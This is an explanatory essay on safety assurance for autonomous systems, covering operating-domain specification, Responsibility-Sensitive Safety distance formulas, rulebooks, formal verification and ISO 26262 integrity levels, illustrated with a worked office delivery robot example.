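# Justified confidence in the safety of autonomous systems: required behaviour, evidence and hazards

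## What safety assurance must establish

Safety assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe. It requires evidence, so a developer's unsupported confidence is not assurance, and neither is safety that no one can demonstrate. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, distinguishes assurance from "ensurance", which would guarantee that a system is trustworthy, and from insurance, which lessens the consequences after something has gone wrong.

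Engineers have long sought this kind of confidence for aircraft, cars and factory robots, which traditionally worked under a person's control or supervision. An autonomous system is free from direct human control and makes decisions that a person would otherwise have made. Driverless cars, drones and delivery robots are the usual examples. The category has no sharp boundary, because any program makes decisions of a sort. In its *Body of Knowledge definitions*, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) at the University of York classes a kettle that switches itself off at the boil as automatic, but treats stopping at a red light, or telling a person from a lamp-post, as the sort of decision that makes a system autonomous. AAIP expects the word "autonomous" to fit where the environment is open, the options are very many or even unlimited, and it is uncertain what is going on or what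 to do about it. Dstl instead emphasises the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated.

### Why autonomy strains older practice

Autonomy is not new, and it has not always been hard to make safe. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) counts London's Docklands Light Railway as an autonomous system and notes that such railways have good safety records. Their designers could know in advance most of what a train would meet, because physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, but a car on a public road has neither protection.

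An autonomous vehicle also lacks a human driver, who would do a good deal of safety work that no specification mentions. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way, such as how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist or what to do when a lorry has shed its load. Without the driver, somebody has to settle those details beforehand or leave them to the machine, which lacks the understanding of the world that people pick up as they grow up. McDermid and colleagues regard this as the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems.

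Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, make a related complaint about the vocabulary of industry safety standards, which assumes a human supervisor and concentrates on reducing the risk from specific, identified hazards. They list four things that widen the problem once the driver has gone:

- The vehicle operates in an open world.
- It has to enforce its own limits. A person sees fog and pulls over; a driverless car has to recognise for itself that it can no longer see well enough to go on.
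- It joins a loose system of other road users, machines and institutions that nobody designed as a whole.
- It has to respect legal and ethical constraints.

Machine learning also makes the required behaviour harder to specify, because a learned component gets its behaviour from training data instead of written rules. For example, developers don't write down what a pedestrian looks like. They supply many labelled pictures and use them to train a model, which must then handle pictures that were not in the training data. The objective is therefore defined only indirectly, by the examples. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for the wider problem that the normal conditions for writing a complete specification are missing. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) trace how the open setting and the use of AI lead to emergent complexity in the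 system as a whole, which in turn leads to uncertainty in the assurance process itself.

Dstl says that people want autonomous systems because they can respond to the unexpected, but that this ability makes it hard to be confident in how they will behave.

Researchers disagree about how much of the older practice has to change. McDermid and colleagues think that the established principles still hold, such as looking for single points of failure, but that the methods need supplementing or revising where autonomy makes them inadequate. Koopman and Widen would go further and rewrite the core definitions. Their case looks strongest where a vehicle does something wrong without causing immediate harm, such as breaking a traffic law, because a method built around a list of hazards may not cover such behaviour. The two positions are compatible in practice, since a team can keep its fault analysis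 and still widen its idea of what safety covers.

### A worked example: the office delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries post and parcels around one floor of an office. The figures given for it are invented. Its top speed is 1.5 m/s, roughly a walking pace. It takes 0.5 s to react to an obstacle, and its brakes then slow it at 1.5 m/s². A laser scanner measures distances, and a camera feeds a learned component that detects people. When the robot cannot go on, its fallback is to stop and call a member of staff.

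At top speed the robot rolls 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m before the brakes act. Braking takes another 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m. The robot therefore needs 1.5 m and 1.5 seconds to stop.

McDermid and colleagues describe any such system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. For the robot, one turn of the cycle might go as follows:

1. Sensing. The scanner reports a surface 2.1 m ahead, and the camera delivers an image. These are sensed properties, direct measurements of the surroundings.
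2. Understanding. Software works out that the surface is a person walking from left to right. This is a derived property, in the way that an aircraft derives its altitude from air pressure. Sensed and derived properties together form the world model, the system's picture of its situation.
3. Deciding. The robot selects a course of action that serves its purpose: slow down, wait, or steer round.
4. Acting. The robot slows. The person notices and steps aside, and so the scene that the scanner measures on the next turn is already different.

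Ordinary code, learned components or a mixture can carry out these stages. Separating the stages helps when something goes wrong, because it distinguishes two faults that look identical to an observer. Suppose the robot brushes against someone in a grey suit. The learned component may have mistaken the suit for part of a grey wall, in which case the world model was wrong but the decision was reasonable given that model. Or the robot may have located the person correctly and chosen to pass with two centimetres to spare. More training pictures may fix the first fault but not the second, which needs a rule about clearance. York's researchers therefore analyse the two separately, and ask which decisions would be undesirable even with a perfect world model.

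### The basic terms

The definitions below follow AAIP, with the office robot supplying the examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition of the system that can lead to an accident through normal events and actions | The robot approaches a blind corner at full speed |
| Risk | The severity of a harm multiplied by its probability | A bruised shin, once in 10,000 trips |
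| Safety | The degree of freedom from hazard risk | Halving the top speed makes the robot safer, though not perfectly safe |
| Verification | Checking that the system meets its specification | An engineer measures whether the robot stops within 1.5 m |
| Validation | Checking that the specification itself is right | An engineer asks whether 1.5 m is short enough for this building's corners |
| Random failure | A failure from chance events, mostly physical, that statistics can describe | A worn brake cable snaps |
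| Systematic failure | A failure from a flaw in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance | Every robot of this model takes a glass door for open space |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after all risk reduction measures | With speed limits and soft bumpers in place, someone may still trip over the robot |

A hazard exists before any accident and does not require one. The robot at the blind corner has done no harm yet, but harm could follow without any further failure if a colleague walks round the corner with a cup of tea. Hazards also depend on the setting. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that would present different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home, even if it were physically the same machine. Engineers therefore assess a system for a stated operating domain, the conditions in which it may act on its own.

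Under these definitions, safety is a matter of degree, and they don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Even York's own guide to building safety cases, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), assumes this has already been decided.

Multiplying severity by probability can also mislead if it ignores how often the risk arises. Dstl therefore adds exposure, which grows with the number of systems and the time they spend in use. Say the robot bruises someone once in 10,000 trips and makes 50 trips a day. One robot then causes a bruise about every 200 days, and a thousand robots cause five a day. The risk per trip is the same, but the fleet needs much more assurance than the single robot. Likewise, a transatlantic airliner needs more assurance than a handful of devices in brief use.

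Dstl sums up verification as "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?" A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a robot that meets its requirement to stop within 1.5 m, but needs the full distance, is still unsafe in corridors where people can step out from a corner one metre ahead.

Random and systematic failures need different remedies. A second brake protects against a snapped cable, but a second copy of the same software does not protect against the glass door, because both copies contain the same flaw. Errors in learned components usually come from the training data or the design, which makes them systematic, yet engineers mostly report them as a rate, such as the number of people missed per thousand, as if they were chance events.

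### The three aspects

In 2018 and 2019, the York programme framed the work of assurance under three technical headings: defining required behaviour, implementing a system to provide that behaviour, and understanding and controlling deviations from it. A deviation is any departure from required behaviour during operation, whatever its cause. AAIP (2020) kept these headings in its first free practical guidance, where they and a heading on approval covered 67 areas for developers to consider. Excellent work under two of the technical headings cannot make up for neglect of the third, as the office robot shows.

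If safety assurance neglects the required behaviour, a robot can meet its specification and still create a hazard. For example, a robot that is required to stop where it is whenever it cannot go on may get stuck and stop in front of a fire door. Its builders may have implemented the specification flawlessly and have good evidence that they did. Checking for deviations would not reveal the problem, because a deviation is a departure from required behaviour and the robot did what was required. The problem can be found only by examining the requirement itself.

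Now suppose that the requirement is right and includes stopping within 1.5 m, among other things, but nobody has gathered evidence that the robot can do so. With a full load of parcels, the brakes manage only 1.0 m/s². The braking distance rises from 0.75 m to 1.125 m, and the robot needs 1.875 m in all. A good plan for rare deviations helps little against a shortfall that recurs on every heavy trip. The plan also relies on bumpers and cut-off switches, which somebody has to build and test too.

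Dstl sorts the evidence for this aspect into two kinds. Process-based evidence shows which procedures people had for developing the system and whether they followed them. Product-based evidence comes from tests, evaluations and in-service experience of the system itself. Dstl expects an assurance case (the structured argument that brings the evidence together) to use both. It also wants developers to try hard to make the system misbehave, and it treats a lack of unfavourable evidence as a sign that they probably have not looked hard enough.

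Last, even if the requirement is right and the robot demonstrably met it on the day of delivery, the robot and the building will change, and the original evidence may no longer apply. Brake pads wear, coffee dries on the camera lens, and the tenants hang a large mirror at the end of a corridor, though the learned component has never encountered the robot's reflection. Well-designed parts can also fail at random without any such change. Somebody has to work out how the robot could depart from its required behaviour, and arrange for it to detect this and respond safely.

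The headings overlap more for an autonomous system than for a conventional one. Engineers traditionally break a clear overall intention into ever more precise requirements, test the small pieces, and use the results to reason about the whole system. Dstl observes that this process is much less precise with AI, so the pieces of evidence fit together poorly. It also points out that training data partly expresses the requirements. If the robot's training pictures include no wheelchair users, the team has arguably both left out a requirement and built a faulty detector. If separate departments write the requirements and build the detector, both could easily miss the problem.

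Regulatory approval, the programme's fourth heading, differs from the others because it is a judgement on evidence that the technical work has already produced, and does not change the system itself. An authority may reject a safe system because its makers cannot justify their confidence in it, or approve an unsafe one because the file is persuasive. In a report for the UK Department for Transport on automated vehicles, the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) placed engineering and evidence gathering in a separate phase before any application for approval. Two approvals follow, one for the vehicle and one for the vehicle in the place where it will operate. After that comes monitoring, which tests the safety case's assumptions against data from service, followed by remedial action where the data show a need for it, and proposals to change the vehicle or the service.

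### Where confidence mainly comes from

Few engineers would drop any of this work. They differ over which part of it deserves the most trust, and so over where the next month of effort should go. Most practitioners combine the following five views, which makes them differences of emphasis:

- An exact definition: if people state the required behaviour precisely enough, they can check, and sometimes prove, that the system keeps to it.
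- Disciplined development: careful and documented work at every step keeps out flaws that a final test would probably miss.
- Measured performance: the best guide to how safely a system will behave is how it has behaved, in numbers, over many tests and much use.
- Hazard control: confidence grows as engineers seek out the ways in which the system could do harm and put something in the way of each.
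- An explicit argument: evidence justifies confidence only when someone has written down, in a safety case, why it shows that the system is safe, so that other people can attack the reasoning.

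## Confidence from an exact definition of required behaviour

Engineers who start from specification argue that a test needs an expected result and a proof needs a statement to prove, so neither can begin until somebody has written down what the system should do. A tester can record that the office robot passed 40 cm from a visitor, but can't mark that as a pass or a fail without a rule about clearance.

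A definition of right behaviour also addresses failures that reliable parts cannot prevent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when all its parts work as intended. A car with flawless electronics can still hit someone because its driving logic is bad. The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, knew of no standard for nominal safety.

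A proof about the driving rules also doesn't depend on mileage. They thought the main alternative, counting miles, was hopeless. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to support a claim of one fatality per billion hours, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

Any such proof needs a statement of where the system may operate, as well as a statement of how it must behave there.

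### Writing down the operating domain

In York's SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues put this work first. A team lists what the system can do on its own, then the operating domain, then the scenarios that could arise in it, and checks each list. The lists affect one another. For example, the guidance's office robot cannot load or unload packages, so a person has to do it, and the team need not consider a robot arm dropping a parcel on someone's foot.

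ISO 34503 (2023) is the international standard for specifying a road vehicle's operating domain. It sorts the conditions under three headings: scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. For each condition, the developer states what is inside and outside the domain.

The right level of detail is difficult to choose. If the domain for an office robot lists only "doors", nobody may notice that a laser scanner can fail to detect a translucent one, so Hawkins and colleagues want the material stated as well. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they want children and adults listed separately, because the differences between them affect safety. But every added detail multiplies the number of combinations to analyse, and ten conditions with three possible values each already give 59,049.

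Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, propose starting with a coarse description and adding detail only when safety analysis shows it is needed. They tried this on delivery robots at their university. The first version listed rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, banned the robots from stairways and toilets, and limited them to the working day. Safety analysis then identified objects that sensors might miss. The team chose sensors and tested them in a laboratory on a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container, under light of different brightness, colour temperature and angle. No single sensor detected all three objects in all conditions, so the description had to include the objects and the lighting, but not, for example, the colour of the carpet.

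This keeps the description manageable, but it relies on analysts noticing which details matter, and Osborne and Hawkins had tried the approach on only one application. They also found that the car industry doesn't agree on what an operational design domain is. Some definitions cover the conditions the system was designed for, others cover the conditions in which it can operate safely, and one covers everything it could meet on the road. A car could easily be inside its domain under one definition and outside it under another.

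The domain for the hypothetical office robot might look like this, using the three ISO headings and one more for the way people use it:

| Heading | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Level corridors and open areas on one floor; opaque doors | Stairs, lifts and toilets; glass doors with no marking at scanner height |
| Environmental conditions | Dry floor; light of at least 100 lux | Wet floor; dimmer light |
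| Dynamic elements | Adults on foot or in wheelchairs, moving at up to 1.5 m/s; other robots | Children; anyone running |
| Use | Working days, 8 am to 6 pm; loads up to 20 kg | Nights and weekends; heavier loads |

The table shows which conditions somebody has to enforce. Listing "children" in the right-hand column does not keep children out of the office, so either the robot has to recognise a child and stop, or the building's managers have to keep the robots in their docks on days when families visit.

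A system that leaves its domain need not stop at once. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "reduced operating domain", a narrower set of conditions for a system that has lost some of its abilities. In their example, a passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors fail may continue at low speed, using its short-range sensors, until it has taken the passengers somewhere safe. The change to a reduced domain needs a trigger that a monitor can detect. Osborne and Hawkins recommend a gap between the thresholds for leaving and returning. The office robot could slow down below 100 lux and return to normal speed only above 120 lux. With a single threshold, fast-moving clouds could make it speed up and slow down every few seconds.

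### From the domain to scenarios

A domain lists the conditions but not what happens in them. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish a scene, which is a snapshot, from a scenario, which is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. For example, a robot in a corridor with office staff is a scene, which becomes a scenario if the robot and a member of staff then approach the same right-angled bend from opposite sides.

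Engineers can derive scenarios by taking one of the system's tasks and asking how each part of the domain could affect it. For the task of following a planned path, Osborne and Hawkins list twelve complications. For example, the light may be too dim or too bright, a door or forbidden zone may lie on the route, or the robot may reach a blind corner, run out of charge or get trapped between objects. These complications can occur together, so if each is either present or absent, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, not counting variations such as a person's walking speed. Osborne and Hawkins found a text list like this hard to maintain and drew diagrams of the activity instead.

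Hawkins and colleagues say that reviewers with different kinds of experience should then check the list of scenarios for omissions, perhaps with the help of simulations. Data from systems already in service can also reveal missing scenarios. The guidance acknowledges that no list can cover everything that might happen on an urban street, a problem discussed in a later section.

Nobody can write a separate instruction for every scenario, so a specification also needs general rules. The best-known set for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

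### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They don't promise that the car will never be in an accident, because no car can ensure that. If a car is surrounded by traffic on a motorway, it can't stop another driver from swerving into it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) makes the same point about single vehicles in public traffic.

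The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts interpret "reasonable" case by case. RSS replaces the word with definitions precise enough for a computer, and builds them around five rules:

1. Don't run into someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, never as something to take.
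4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, do so.

The rule about running into someone from behind shows how the method works. The rear car must keep enough distance to stop safely even if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. To calculate that distance, RSS assumes the worst behaviour it allows on both sides. The front car brakes as hard as the model permits. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes as gently as the model permits. The minimum safe distance is

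d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols, with values for an example, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe distance from the nose of the rear car to the tail of the front car | to be found |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| w | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 2 m/s² |
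| b | Weakest braking of the rear car after its response time | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m, plus ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 m to brake to a stop. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m, or about 40 m.

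Comparing stopping distances is enough because once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

RSS calls a situation "dangerous" when the gap is below d, and defines a proper response to it. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b while the situation remains dangerous. If it has stopped, it must remain stopped until the gap is safe again.

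The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction over time. A car that obeys the rule sets off only when the gap is safe, and the gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen. At the moment it becomes unsafe, the gap is still just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, even if the front car brakes as hard as permitted. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the rear car at a standstill. Both are conditions the proof has already covered, so the same argument applies from there.

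The exact wording of the definitions matters because it determines whether a car can consider each nearby vehicle separately. RSS lets a car work out a limit on its acceleration for each vehicle, then obey the strictest. If the proper response also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver ahead. The planner would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and needs a different proof.

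Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same approach to oncoming cars, sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. They argue that there would be no accidents if every road user kept to the model's assumptions and responded properly. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to driver-assistance systems, and its guarantee also requires all agents to comply. RSS still makes a car cautious around a drunk driver, who does not comply, but it cannot guarantee that there will be no accident.

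### Who chooses the numbers

Critics object that the guarantee depends on its parameters being right, and the example supports them. Suppose the rear car follows at exactly 40.375 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The front car then stops in 20 m, which leaves the rear car 5 m short of the distance it may need. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary car at √(2 × 4 × 5) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h, even though it obeyed the rule throughout.

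Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the rear car can't know how hard the car in front is able to brake. A very high value for B would cover nearly every case, but would also make the car drive very defensively. At 10 m/s² the safe distance is about 45 m. With no limit it is about 65 m, because the rear car has to treat the car ahead as if it were already standing still. Normal traffic could not flow like that. They reply that human drivers make the same kind of assumption without stating it, and that regulators should set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads and for robotic and human drivers.

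I find no better answer in principle, since any car that moves among others has to assume something about them.

 

The reply makes the choice of parameter values explicit, so regulators and engineers can dispute it and data can help settle it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites work that calibrates the parameters against recordings of everyday driving.

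IEEE 2846, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, addresses part of this task. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not prescribe the values, so two manufacturers could both follow the standard, choose 8 and 10 m/s² for the same parameter, and keep different distances in the same traffic.

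### A safety requirement for the office robot

The same reasoning works at walking pace. Hawkins and colleagues recommend fixed sentence patterns for safety requirements, built on words such as "while", "when" and "if", to reduce ambiguity. They also want a requirement to describe what an observer could see the whole system do, and to leave the brakes and sensors for later, more detailed requirements. For the robot, the result might be:

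*While the robot is moving, when a person is in its path, the robot shall come to a standstill before the gap between them falls below 0.3 m.*

If the person then walks into the stationary robot, the robot has still met the requirement because, as in RSS, the requirement covers only the robot's own conduct.

The team has to record its assumptions next to the sentence. In this example, it assumes that people approach at no more than 1.5 m/s, that the robot reacts within 0.5 s while holding its speed, and that its brakes achieve at least 1.0 m/s² with a full load. Under these assumptions, the loaded robot needs 1.875 m and 2 seconds to stop from its top speed of 1.5 m/s. The person covers 3 m in those 2 seconds. With the 0.3 m margin, the robot has to detect people from 1.875 + 3 + 0.3 = 5.175 m away.

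It can't do that at a blind corner where it sees only 2 m ahead, so it has to slow down. At speed s, the distance it needs is

0.5s + s²/2 + 1.5 × (0.5 + s) + 0.3

and this stays within 2 m up to a speed of about 0.43 m/s. The one sentence has therefore produced a detection range for the sensors and a speed limit of, say, 0.4 m/s at corners. Engineers can test both.

It also shows why the domain excludes children. A child running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m before the robot begins to brake. If children were included, the robot would have to take each blind corner at about 6 cm/s, which would make the post late. The owners could accept the delay, put up mirrors at the corners, or keep the robots away from children.

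### When rules conflict

A specification with several rules needs a way to decide between them when they conflict. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb and a car can avoid her only by crossing a solid line. If all the rules count equally, the car has no lawful option, though any sensible driver would cross the line if the other lane was clear.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) identifies a related gap in RSS. Its rules are written as equations of motion, not in a logic, so nobody can formally derive what they imply together. The paper supplies a logic of obligations and permissions, in which a car is obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively. The logic leaves out the equations so that its conclusions don't depend on how a particular car moves.

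*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) introduces rulebooks, which deal with conflicts between rules by ranking some rules above others. Each rule is a function that scores every possible course of events by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

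In the pedestrian example, staying in lane obeys the rule about lines but seriously breaks the rule about hitting people. Crossing the line avoids the pedestrian but breaks the rule about lines. The rule about people ranks higher, so the car crosses the line. If the car can stop in its lane without hitting anyone, that option is better than both of the others because it breaks neither rule.

The ranking doesn't have to be complete. A regulator could rank the protection of people above traffic law and leave a manufacturer to rank comfort against punctuality. Until somebody does, the rulebook ranks neither a smooth late trip nor a jerky punctual one above the other. An incomplete ranking accurately reflects what people have and haven't decided, but a car still has to act, so developers need to settle any ties that matter.

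Strict ranking also has a drawback. If the top rule measured the probability of injury, any reduction in that probability, however small, would justify breaking every rule below it, and the car might repeatedly weave across lane lines for a negligible benefit. Rulebook writers can avoid this by giving risks below some threshold a score of zero, but they must then justify that number too.

### What a formal proof covers

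When required behaviour is defined exactly, engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property. A model checker is a program that explores every state the model can reach. A theorem prover uses logical deduction, so it can handle quantities such as speed that have infinitely many values. Both can cover cases that no tester would have thought to try.

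*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the theorem prover KeYmaera X to RSS. Its model combines the car's choices with the car's continuous motion, and the proof shows that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. The method then translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Because the proof applies to the model, whether a car behaves like the model still has to be checked. Monitors derived from the model measure how well a simulated car agrees with it.

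*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail robot similar to the office robot. It serves eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. It starts with 20 units of charge, uses one for each move and regains four at each charging step. At every stage it either stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring office, with equal probability for each option. The diagram of its software has only eight states, but the number grows to 643,972 when the model checker includes positions, battery levels and other details.

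One requirement was that the robot's probability of running flat should be below 0.5 at each office away from the charger. The checker confirmed this for all eight offices, in about 40 seconds each. The result is exact, but the requirement is weak, because all eight probabilities could be below 0.5 while the robot was almost certain to run flat somewhere. Another requirement was only that some path exists on which the robot doesn't get stuck. An engineer who read "verified" in a report without looking up the property could easily believe that the robot was much more reliable than anyone had shown.

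Translating a requirement from English to logic can also lose part of its meaning. Yan and colleagues require a gas-detecting robot to drop a flag when it finds dangerous gas. Their formal version compares the sequences of events the software can produce with those the requirement allows. A robot that found gas and then froze would pass this comparison, because it would never have done anything forbidden. Ruling it out takes a separate check for deadlock, which they also require.

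They used a theorem prover for an underwater vehicle because its model contains real-valued quantities that their model checker could not handle. They proved that the safety monitor, which guards against collisions with undersea structures, can never reach a state from which it cannot continue. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the monitor reacts at the right distance.

Yan and colleagues assume that the requirements and models are valid, and mostly reuse models that earlier researchers had validated. They acknowledge that their models are small by industrial standards. Within those limits, the proofs are stronger than any test of the same software model could be. The proofs for the mail robot depend on every move using exactly one unit of charge. A heavy parcel or an ageing battery would break that assumption, and the checker could not detect it.

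### What the system perceives

The remaining objection is that the RSS formula takes the gap and the speeds as known, but a car has only its sensors' estimates of them. If the true gap is 35 m but the sensors measure it as 42 m, the planner correctly calculates that 42 m exceeds the minimum safe gap of 40.375 m, and the car carries on even though it is too close.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that planning and sensing need different kinds of evidence. Other drivers react to a car's decisions, so engineers cannot use recordings to check whether its planning is safe. They can check its sensing on recorded data with known right answers, because what the sensors detect depends much less on the car's decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recordings are then enough to support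 a target of one fatality per billion hours.

The saving comes from multiplying the detectors' failure probabilities. If each of two detectors fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the failures may not be independent. Heavy rain could degrade a camera and a laser scanner together, which would make joint failures far more common than the calculated rate. In laboratory tests by Osborne and Hawkins, which sensors could detect an object depended on the object and the light, so a robot with several sensors may have only one that works for a glass container in the dark.

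Engineers can build a known measurement error into the formula. If the car may overestimate the gap by 2 m and the front car's speed by 1 m/s, it can assume both errors are at their maximum. At a true speed of 19 m/s, the front car would stop in about 22.6 m instead of 25 m, which raises the safe distance to about 42.8 m. The car should then keep a measured gap of at least 44.8 m to allow for the 2 m error. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* lists research that accounts for perceptual uncertainty more systematically.

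A margin like this helps when the car has detected an obstacle but measured it badly. It doesn't help when the car has failed to detect the obstacle, because there is then no gap to put into the formula. Confidence that the car will detect the obstacle has to come from how its developers built and tested the detector.

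## Confidence from disciplined design and development

The safety standards for cars and aircraft are based on the distinction between random and systematic failures. A brake cable snapping is a random failure, and engineers can estimate how often it will happen by testing a sample of cables of the same type. Systematic failures come from design errors, such as a robot mistaking glass doors for open space. They have no fixed rate, because the number of failures depends on how many glass doors the robot meets. Engineers also cannot calculate in advance how many design errors remain, because they would fix any they knew about.

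ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours for the most critical functions, but it sets no such target for software.

Supporters of this tradition conclude that confidence in a design has to come from how people built and checked it. Errors are often easier to see at the step where they enter than in the finished product. Suppose one person in 500 in the robot's test pictures uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses every wheelchair user because the training pictures contained none. Its overall score drops by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. A reviewer who compared the training pictures with the operating domain, which includes wheelchair users, would probably find the omission in an afternoon.

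Checking of this kind is expensive, so the standards demand more of it where a failure would do more harm.

### Integrity levels

ISO 26262 grades its demands by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. A team assigns the levels in the concept phase, the subject of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, before it designs any hardware or software. It rates each hazard on three scales:

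- Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from E1 for very rare driving situations to E4 for those that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level. Adding the ratings gives the same result: 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

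For example, a fault in a lane-keeping system might make a car drift out of its lane on a motorway. A resulting crash could kill someone (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). Most drivers would feel the pull and hold the wheel straight, so a team might choose C2. The three ratings add up to 9, which means level C.

In a driverless car, nobody is holding the wheel. Controllability also counts people in other vehicles, who may get out of the way, but a team could hardly claim that nine in ten would. The rating therefore becomes C3 and the integrity level rises to D. Many other hazards move up for the same reason, and where controllability is always C3, only severity and exposure distinguish them. The developers also have to replace the driver's role, perhaps with a second steering channel that can take over, and that channel needs its own integrity level. This supports Koopman and Widen's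 complaint that the industry's standards assume a human supervisor.

A higher level brings stricter methods. ISO 26262 highly recommends tests that run every statement in the code at level A, and at level D it adds the same recommendation for tests that show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Both measures reveal little about a typical neural network, because it performs the same arithmetic on every picture, so a single picture runs all the code. Learned components therefore need a different scale of rigour. The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems and advises which techniques to use at each level of criticality.

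### Passing requirements down and checking them back up

Engineers often draw the traditional breakdown of requirements as a V, with requirements for smaller and smaller parts down one side and the matching tests up the other.

In the simplest case, the office robot approaches a stationary person at top speed with no load. It needs 1.5 m to stop (0.75 m reacting and 0.75 m braking) and must leave a gap of 0.3 m, so it has to detect the person from at least 1.8 m away.

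Several parts of the system share the reaction time budget of 0.5 s. The team might allow 0.1 s for the sensors to deliver their data, 0.2 s for the learned detector, 0.1 s for planning and 0.1 s for the brakes to engage.

The detector will also miss people in some frames, so it needs more than one chance to detect them. At 10 frames a second, the robot moves 0.15 m between frames. If the detector can detect people from 2.1 m, it gets three frames, at 2.1, 1.95 and 1.8 m, before it is too late. Suppose it misses a person in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss all three in 0.05³ of approaches, or one in 8,000. But successive frames look almost the same, so a grey suit that blends into the wall in one will probably do so in the next. In the worst case, the detector misses all three in one approach out of 20. The team therefore has to set a requirement for whole approaches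 as well as for single frames.

| Part | Requirement | Check on the way back up |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Report any surface in the robot's path from at least 1.8 m | Laboratory tests with different materials and lighting |
| Learned person detector | Find a person at 1.8 to 2.1 m in 95% of frames, and at least once in 999 of 1,000 approaches; answer within 0.2 s | Labelled pictures and recorded approaches that the developers have not seen |
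| Brakes | Engage within 0.1 s and slow the robot at 1.5 m/s² | Bench tests |
| Assembled robot | Stop within 1.5 m from 1.5 m/s | Measured stops on an office floor |
| Robot in the building | Keep the 0.3 m gap | Runs towards a dummy in the corridors |

With a full load and a person walking towards the robot, the required distance rises from 1.8 m to the 5.175 m calculated earlier. The robot and the person approach each other at 3 m/s, so they get another 0.6 m closer over three frames, and the detector has to detect the person from about 5.8 m away.

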